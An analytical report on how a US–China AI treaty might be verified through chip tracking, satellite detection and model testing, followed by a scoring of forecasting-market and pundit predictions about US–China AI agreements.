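Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty focus on chips because, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and inspectors can measure how much computing the chips do. A treaty could therefore ban any training run above a certain number of operations.

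*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this kind. Inspectors would have to follow new chips from the factory, monitor the chips in declared data centres and find any that a country had hidden. Following new chips looks feasible because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

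Satellites can find large hidden data centres more easily than small ones. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out from above. A site with the power of 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

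A rough calculation suggests that satellites could help to enforce a loose limit on training but not a strict one. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would then need about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest ceiling on training in the eight proposals, and almost 80 years to reach 10²⁷, the loosest. A site with 100,000 chips could reach the loosest ceiling in less than ten months, but a country would find a site of that size difficult to hide.

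A loose limit also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to do more with the same chips. Lamberth and Scharre cite research that found the computing needed for a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. A limit loose enough to enforce easily might therefore soon allow the systems the treaty was meant to prevent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check declared data centres. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.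 A state could probably evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record a data centre's traffic, but offers only a schematic design.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would require owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't tell what it is doing. This would probably make up for weak verification technology, but it would make the treaty much more expensive for companies and harder for either government to accept.

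Chip tracking has made the most political progress, because the US government wants to stop chip smuggling. In the leading method, servers at known locations send a signal to a chip and use its reply to estimate where it is. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that this could help enforcement at a feasible cost but had "significant shortcomings". The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a congressman that it could meet them.

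In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to its annual defence legislation. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the bill allows "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrive. The bill would give China no right to check American chips. A treaty could use the same technology, but it would have to apply to both countries.

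Shared tests of AI models could expose each side's secrets. Software can reduce this risk by running a test on private data and revealing only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. Each could inspect the code before it ran on the others' private data. Harack thinks this method is good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both countries would oversee. The test questions may also need to stay secret, since a developer who knows them can train a model to pass.

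The technology may also arrive late. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that checks built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari published the review, the checks would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Money and trial inspections could speed this up. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that disputes over law and sovereignty may stop a treaty before technical limits do, though they didn't study how the United States and China would check each other.

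The evidence that difficulty with verification has blocked a treaty is mostly theoretical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether countries can verify it. That is plausible, but the United States and China have not publicly negotiated a limit on AI development, so there is no failed negotiation to examine.

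### Export controls, and trading chips for safety

The effect of export controls on talks is easier to see. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including those made in foreign factories with American equipment, and of the equipment itself. It added further restrictions in October 2023. The United States wanted to keep China from building the most capable AI, but *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) explains that Chinese companies could still use the chips remotely through data centres in other countries.

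The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters must now check whether anyone in China or another country under an American arms embargo owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence.

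The US rule tightening access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same day. China Books Review had said Beijing would regard tighter chip controls as a break with the 2025 truce, but the meeting went ahead. New controls evidently don't rule out talks, though they may limit what China will agree to.

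Many Chinese analysts think that the controls contradict American talk of cooperation, and some American writing supports that view. Lamberth and Scharre wanted the United States to hold back China's production of advanced chips and keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so that Washington could control their access to computing power. They presented this as groundwork for arms control, but a Chinese official could reasonably read it as a plan to make American dominance permanent. Ansari similarly objects that chips with a remote off switch would give the countries that produce them power over everyone else.

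Singer wrote that the United States had rejected "chips for safety" in 2024 and should do so again in 2026. Under such a deal, Washington would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. He didn't argue the point at length, but weak verification is a strong reason to refuse, because the United States might never know whether China was keeping its promises after receiving the chips. The Chinese had also come to Geneva hoping for relief from the controls, so the offer would have rewarded them for making safety commitments conditional on concessions.

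Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could avoid part of this problem. If inspectors could do this, Washington could allow harmless uses and would have less need to ban exports to whole countries. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post goes further, arguing that a treaty could replace American export controls with limits on computing power that apply equally to both countries.

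China could also end the dispute by making enough advanced chips of its own. It would then have less reason to resent the controls, but inspectors could no longer track new chips through a few factories outside China. Ansari cites a study that found very strict controls can speed up a rival's efforts to become self-sufficient. The controls may therefore be shortening the period in which a treaty based on chips is practical.

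### The dispute over copying models

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. It is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distilling their models to build competing products.

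The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, giving Chinese experts more access to American models, even for safety tests, could shrink the American lead. That risk makes American officials warier of the cooperation that a treaty would require.

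Distillation could also undermine a treaty that limited the size of training runs. Ansari describes how a company could train a large model above the limit, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below the limit. Inspectors who saw only the smaller training run would find nothing wrong. The two countries would need a common rule on distillation, so Washington would be asking Beijing to restrict something Chinese officials regard as normal. Still, the two governments reached a modest agreement less than three weeks after the accusation, when they announced their incident channel.

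### What rivals can share without losing an advantage

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of working together. Joint research could make dangerous AI more powerful everywhere, help one country catch up, expose national secrets, or let one side plant a hidden flaw in the other's systems.

They concluded that verification methods and written safety procedures were easier to share than computing infrastructure or model evaluations. Written procedures mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can often be limited to confirming a claim a developer has already made, so it need not reveal much else. Evaluations are more sensitive because a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

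Singer contributed to the paper, yet a year later he wanted the two governments to begin with testing. His limits on what they should share remove much of the conflict. He also wanted AI companies to advise American officials so that nobody gave away secrets by accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk evaluations, certain verification methods and risk-management standards among the areas where rivals have a common interest. But it cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support.

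American and Chinese scientists could develop ways to check compliance with an AI treaty before their governments decide whether to sign one. Cooperation during the Cold War gives some encouragement. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made an accidental war less likely, and they were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Later the two countries tested methods of nuclear verification together, which helped them make progress on arms control.

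Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a common definition of an "AI incident", with rules on what to report and to whom. The United States and China agreed to set up their incident channel without publishing a definition or reporting rules. Agreeing on both would reveal few secrets and make the channel more useful, whether or not a treaty followed.

### Whether a treaty would be a good idea

The South China Morning Post article argues for a treaty because it would restrain both countries at once, so neither would fall behind by regulating AI. Since nobody knows when AI will become dangerous enough to justify strict limits, the article proposes that the limits apply only when models come close to posing a global threat. A network of government safety institutes, including China's, would decide when models had reached that point.

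RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) summarises research which found that at least some cooperation would probably leave both countries better able to avoid an unwanted war. The researchers thought such cooperation would take deliberate diplomacy.

Opponents such as Dodge and Hochberg worry that a treaty would reduce US power. Governments may also ban the wrong thing when a technology is new. In 1899 they banned expanding bullets in war, but police forces now use them widely because the bullets are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. A government with records of who owns every advanced chip could use them against its critics as well as against smugglers.

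A conditional treaty would reduce the risk of banning the wrong thing too early, because it would leave most development unrestricted until the danger was close. But the two countries would have to agree on which test results showed that the danger was close. The leading country would have the most to lose from such a result, so it would have the strongest reason to dispute it. The institutes would therefore need a test that both governments trusted before either knew which country it would affect.

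Some supporters of international controls doubt that China would join at the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency that would inspect data centres. It predicts that rivalry, Chinese objections to chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage would keep China out, and describes a body of American allies as more likely. Such a body could test inspection methods but would not limit Chinese AI.

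## Scoring the forecasts

Most claims about a US–China agreement don't include probabilities, but several forecasting websites have published them. On Metaculus, volunteers estimate the probability of an event, and the site scores them afterwards. People bet real money on Polymarket and play money on Manifold, and the market price serves as the forecast. For example, if a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens sells for 47 cents, the price implies a probability of about 47%.

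### What forecasters expected

The main forecasts concern a treaty. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) opened on 12 March 2024, two months before US and Chinese officials met in Geneva, and covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A similar Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, is about whether the two countries will sign one. A worldwide treaty could count for either question if both countries joined it. The later figures for both questions come from the Metaculus question collection *Forecasting AI Futures*.

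| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: both countries party to a treaty | October 2024 | 22 or fewer | 1% by 2025, 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 37% by 2040 |
| Metaculus: the same | Autumn 2025 | 22 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Metaculus: both countries sign a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 1% by 2025, 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| Metaculus: the same | Autumn 2025 | 26 | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035, 50% by 2040 |
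| Metaculus: the two countries agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |

"By 2030" means before 1 January 2030, and likewise for the other years. All the groups except the last are very small, so a few people changing their minds could move the result by several points.

Metaculus also ran a conditional pair with 11 forecasters, who gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did neither. The condition came true and no treaty followed, so the first forecast resolved as No and Metaculus annulled the second. The forecasters apparently thought a ban or forced sale would make a treaty less likely, but nobody can test that belief because only one of the conditions occurred.

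Manifold's bettors considered more drastic agreements. In March 2026, those betting on *AI singularity props* gave a 6% chance that the two governments would sign an agreement before 2027 to restrict frontier research because of extinction risks. With less than four weeks left, the governments have signed no such agreement. Nine traders on Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033 at 23%. That question would also resolve Yes if an American-led coalition adopted a moratorium without China and threatened to enforce it on everyone else, so a Yes could come from confrontation with China.

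Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed a 25% chance, but nobody had traded, so this was only the starting probability. An automated system had written the question in April 2026 and put the chance at 7%. The rules require a single named set of tests and exclude an agreement to recognise each other's standards. They also require endorsement by senior officials, but their examples omit the US Treasury secretary and the Chinese vice premier, who ended up leading the talks.

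### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2025. There was no treaty, so their Brier score is (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. They scored 98.2 on Metaculus's own scale, where a 50% forecast gets 0 and complete confidence in the right answer gets 100.

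The question was easy because the two governments had less than ten months to conclude a treaty they hadn't begun to negotiate. A forecaster who had said 5% would have scored 0.0025, which is also excellent. Scores separate good forecasters from lucky ones only over many questions. Suppose events of some kind happen 70% of the time. Someone who always says 70% will beat someone who always says 60% by an average of 0.01 per question, but luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about nine times that. It would take more than 300 questions to be fairly sure who was better, and the United States and China have provided perhaps a dozen.

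### How much the lack of a treaty shows

The forecasts for 2030 and later can't be scored yet, but the time that has passed without a treaty is some evidence of how accurate they are. The simplest way to measure that evidence is to assume that the chance of a treaty is the same every year.

March 2024 is about 5.8 years before the start of 2030. A 20% chance of a treaty in that period means an 80% chance of none, so the yearly chance *r* must satisfy (1 − *r*)^5.8 = 0.80. *r* is therefore about 3.8%. For the 35% forecast, the same calculation gives about 7.1%.

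By early December 2026, about 2.7 years had passed without a treaty. The chance of that was about 90% at a rate of 3.8% a year and about 82% at 7.1%, so the absence of a treaty favours the lower rate by only about 1.1 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 52%.

Waiting longer does little to show which forecast was better. If there is still no treaty when 2030 begins, that will favour the lower forecast by about 1.2 to 1. A treaty before then would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher forecast by 1.75 to 1. If there is no treaty by 2040, the result will favour the lower of the original forecasts for that year by roughly 2 to 1.

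Assuming a constant rate probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty, so most of the 20% or 35% probability should fall in the later years, and either forecaster should have expected no treaty in 2026. The calculation also treats the twin forecasts as competing predictions of one event, although they are about two different events and could both be right.

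The 9% forecast from June 2026 came from by far the largest group of forecasters. Spread over the two and a half years to 2029, it comes to a little under 4% a year, almost the same as the lower of the two treaty forecasts. This group evidently did not think limits on development were close, even after the presidents agreed in May to hold talks.

### Whether the wording explains the gap

A country usually becomes party to a treaty by ratifying it after signing, so the forecast for signing should be higher. The size of the gap is harder to justify. The forecasts for 2030 were 35% for signing and 20% for becoming a party, and those for 2040 were 71% and 37%.

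Delay between signature and ratification can't account for all of this. Forecasters gave a 35% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty by 2030 but only a 30% chance that they would be party to one by 2035. If every signed treaty eventually took effect, those numbers would imply that ratification takes more than five years. The forecasters may instead have expected many signed treaties never to take effect. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, for example, and neither has ratified it.

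The later figures suggest that the choice of forecasters also mattered. By autumn 2025, the forecast of being party to an agreement by 2035 had fallen from 30% to 25%. The shorter time left would explain that drop, since a constant yearly chance from March 2024 would have brought the forecast to about 26%. But the forecast of signing by 2035 fell from 59% to 40%, and the same calculation gives about 53%. The wording hadn't changed, but seven more people had joined the original 19. Donald Trump's return to office might have made forecasters more pessimistic, but that should have lowered both forecasts by more than the shorter time explains.

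Some of the gap is therefore reasonable, and some probably arose because a few unusually hopeful people answered the question about signing. Anyone who quotes "a 71% chance of a US–China AI treaty by 2040" should add that the figure came from 19 people and fell to 50% within a year.

### Betting on the Beijing summit

Polymarket opened its *Trump-Xi Summit* market on 11 May 2026, three days before the presidents met in Beijing. One of its contracts would pay out if Trump or his administration made a "definitive" announcement of a US–China AI safety channel by 22 May. A dialogue on AI risk or governance would count as a channel.

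On 13 May the price implied a 47% chance, but hardly anyone had bet on it. Struct's *Will Trump announce a U.S.-China AI safety channel?* lists 11 trades that day by seven traders, worth $72 in total. The Yes price fell from 65 cents to 38 cents within about three hours, and no trade was worth more than $13.

After the summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* reported. The White House's list of results didn't mention AI, and by about 18 May Polymarket traders put the chance at 8%. They evidently doubted that Bessent's remark was definitive. China confirmed the dialogue the next day. By 24 May, Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a page that tracks these contracts, listed this one at 100 cents, which suggests a Yes. The page also includes a warning to check how a contract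 settled before relying on a jump in price.

If the contract settled as Yes, the 47% forecast scores 0.28 and the later 8% forecast scores 0.85, so traders who knew what had happened at the summit would have done far worse than those who forecast before it. If it settled as No, the scores are 0.22 and 0.006, and the later traders would have done far better. US–China relations are the same in both cases, and the scores depend on whether a Treasury secretary's remark on television counts as an announcement.

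Other platforms use different criteria for what counts as an agreement. When 25 people on Good Judgment Open (2025) forecast the date of a US–China trade agreement, the rules required both governments to acknowledge the deal publicly. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel would meet that standard, but Bessent's account of a promise on military decisions would not.

### Forecasts about neighbouring subjects

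Two sets of forecasts sometimes come up in discussions of AI agreements, though neither is about one. The first is Metaculus' *Will diplomatic engagement between the U.S. and China on nuclear risk reduction* (2025), which opened and closed on 8 October 2025. A hundred forecasters, including bots, gave a 35% chance that engagement would increase that year. The question doesn't mention AI. Whether engagement increased depends on how much one counts in 2024, the year of the Lima statement.

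*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts from a joint project of the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus. The institute hoped to learn which confidence-building measures might work between the United States and China, but its first questions were about the dangers. Professional forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that each country would make neural networks an essential part of its nuclear command system by 2028. Their median estimates were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

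Those numbers are low partly because the event also had to become public by 2038. One forecaster thought there was a 60% chance that the United States would use the technology and a 35% chance that anyone would find out, which multiply to 21%. For China, the same person said 70% and 15%, or about 11%. China got the lower number, even though the forecaster thought it more likely to use the technology, because it was also more likely to keep the use secret. A forecast of whether either country will keep the Lima pledge would have the same problem.

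### Marking the verbal predictions

Most predictions about US–China agreements are made in words rather than numbers, and giving these two scores is more useful than giving them one. A prediction passes the strict test if the event happened as described and by the date given. Predictions without a date get no strict score. A prediction passes the lenient test if the event, or a weaker version of it, happened by 5 December 2026, even if it came later than predicted.

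Marks for the same forecast can differ widely. In November 2023, the South China Morning Post predicted that Biden and Xi would pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear control. They made no such pledge at Woodside, so the forecast is wrong under strict scoring.

A fair lenient mark for the original report is "half right". The Lima statement a year later banned nothing, but it did concern control of nuclear weapons, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described the result in terms that make the report look far-sighted. There is still no joint text to support the half about autonomous weapons.

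If "poised to pledge" meant 80% (the newspaper gave no figure), the forecast scores 0.64 on the strict reading. On the lenient reading, the nuclear half scores 0.04 and the weapons half 0.64, for an average of 0.34. That is still worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to both.

| Claim | Form of agreement | Deadline | Strict mark | Lenient mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison, October 2023: leading states won't accept a pause, a ban or a world regulator | Binding treaty | None | No mark | Right so far |
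| South China Morning Post, November 2023: the presidents will pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear control | Joint statement | 15 November 2023 | Wrong | Half right |
| Semafor, November 2023: the two countries will likely set up a channel for talks | Official talks | 15 November 2023 | Right | Right |
| Matt Murray, November 2023: the presidents won't reach an "agreement" on AI | Any | 15 November 2023 | Right | Wrong; they agreed to start talks |
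| Joe Wang, November 2023: nuclear command is "low-hanging fruit" | Joint statement | None | No mark | Half right; one sentence took more than a year |
| The Strategist, after October 2023: China is unlikely to help stop dangerous AI from spreading while US controls target it | Any | None | No mark | Right so far |
| Axios and Geopolitechs, May 2024: more official meetings will follow Geneva | Official talks | None | No mark | Right, 28 months later |
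| Aschenbrenner, 2024: a good enough safety treaty is unlikely while the race is close | Treaty with verification | About 2027 | Open | Right so far |
| Amodei, February 2025: without compelling evidence of danger, the two countries will race | Agreement to slow down | 2030 | Open | Right so far |
| Fudan University, May 2026: the dialogue will lean towards trade and advance around export controls | Official talks | None | No mark | Half right; trade officials led it but kept chip controls out |
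| Asia Society, 2026: without capable agencies, leaders' backing produces "a channel rather than a process" | Working channel | None | No mark | Right so far |
| Reuters, July 2026: officials will meet on AI before Xi's visit | Official talks | 24 September 2026 | Right | Right |
| Trump, September 2026: the summit won't add guardrails | Joint statement | 25 September 2026 | Right | Wrong, if an incident channel is a guardrail |

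Only five of the 13 claims have a strict verdict, and four of those are right. This score is a poor measure of foresight because the claims came from the president, a State Department official and newsrooms with inside sources, and all but one appeared within days of the event.

Accepting weaker agreements also helps people who predicted an agreement and hurts people who predicted none, which is why Murray and Trump go from right to wrong. Someone who wants to show that the optimists were right can do so just by choosing the lenient column. The five "right so far" marks deserve some suspicion too, because all five are for predictions that something difficult won't happen, and such predictions usually stay right for a long time.

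### Proposals and reports of opinion

The table leaves out many well-known statements because they are proposals rather than forecasts. In May 2026, for example, the Carnegie Endowment argued that the two governments should start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks before release.

A proposal can contain a forecast. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* is advice, as its title shows, but it also makes a conditional prediction, still untested, that "the rest of the world will follow" once China and the United States lead.

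Reports of what other people think are also easy to mistake for forecasts. Mehta may have been right that American policymakers hardly supported formal talks, even though the presidents agreed to such talks days later, because those policymakers may have had little influence on the decision. In September an article in Jewish World Review mentioned a "prevailing assumption" that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks was impossible. The two governments agreed on their channel later that month. The assumption looks bad in hindsight, but it can't be scored as the forecast of any named person.

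### Remembered hits

People tend to remember predictions that came true. After Lima, it was natural to recall that a newspaper had reported something similar a year earlier. Nothing comparable prompted people to recall the promise on autonomous weapons, because it didn't happen and so made no headlines.

Officials' later recollections of what they expected from Trump's second term have the same weakness, because by then they knew how it had gone.

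The forecasting sites avoid this problem by recording every forecast on the day it is made, but their choice of questions introduces a different bias. Polymarket offered its contract on an AI channel only after the press had reported that AI might be on the summit's agenda. Forecasters who start with that news can look perceptive without having foreseen the important development, that the subject would come back at all.

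### The date of the verdict

The prediction that more official meetings would follow Geneva would have looked wrong 19 months later, in December 2025, and it still looked wrong in early May 2026. Later that month, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported an agreement that promised to end a two-year freeze, and officials met in September.

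The prediction came true two years and four months after Geneva. It would have failed with a two-year deadline and succeeded with a three-year one, so anyone who sets the deadline now, knowing the result, also decides whether the prediction counts as correct.

Scores can depend on when the forecasts are checked. A new meeting would prove "they will meet again" right and "they will never meet again" wrong, but the lack of one so far settles neither forecast. Waiting longer therefore favours the forecast that they will meet. A scorer in late 2025 would have favoured the pessimists about talks, and one in late 2026 would favour the optimists. Both would have reached the same verdict on a binding treaty.

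### Smaller questions

*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) quotes three researchers on forecasting who warned that the precision needed to settle a question rules out "big" ones. "Will the United States and China cooperate on AI risk?" is a big question, so any question a forecasting site substitutes for it will be narrower.

Their remedy was to break a big question into several small, measurable ones. To judge whether US–China tensions would rise, they asked a crowd of mostly graduate students about trade, visas for Chinese workers, American public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. On average, the crowd expected more tension than past trends implied. They did not ask the crowd about an AI agreement. An expectation of growing tension would have been a poor guide to one, because the two governments held their first AI talks while their dispute over chips was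 getting worse.

The same method would suit the promises of 2026. Forecasters could estimate how likely both governments are to do each of the following by the end of 2027: name the offices that run the incident channel, exchange a test message, publish a definition of an incident, and confirm a second round of talks between officials. Each question would have a clear answer within about a year, whereas the treaty questions on Metaculus may stay open until 2040.
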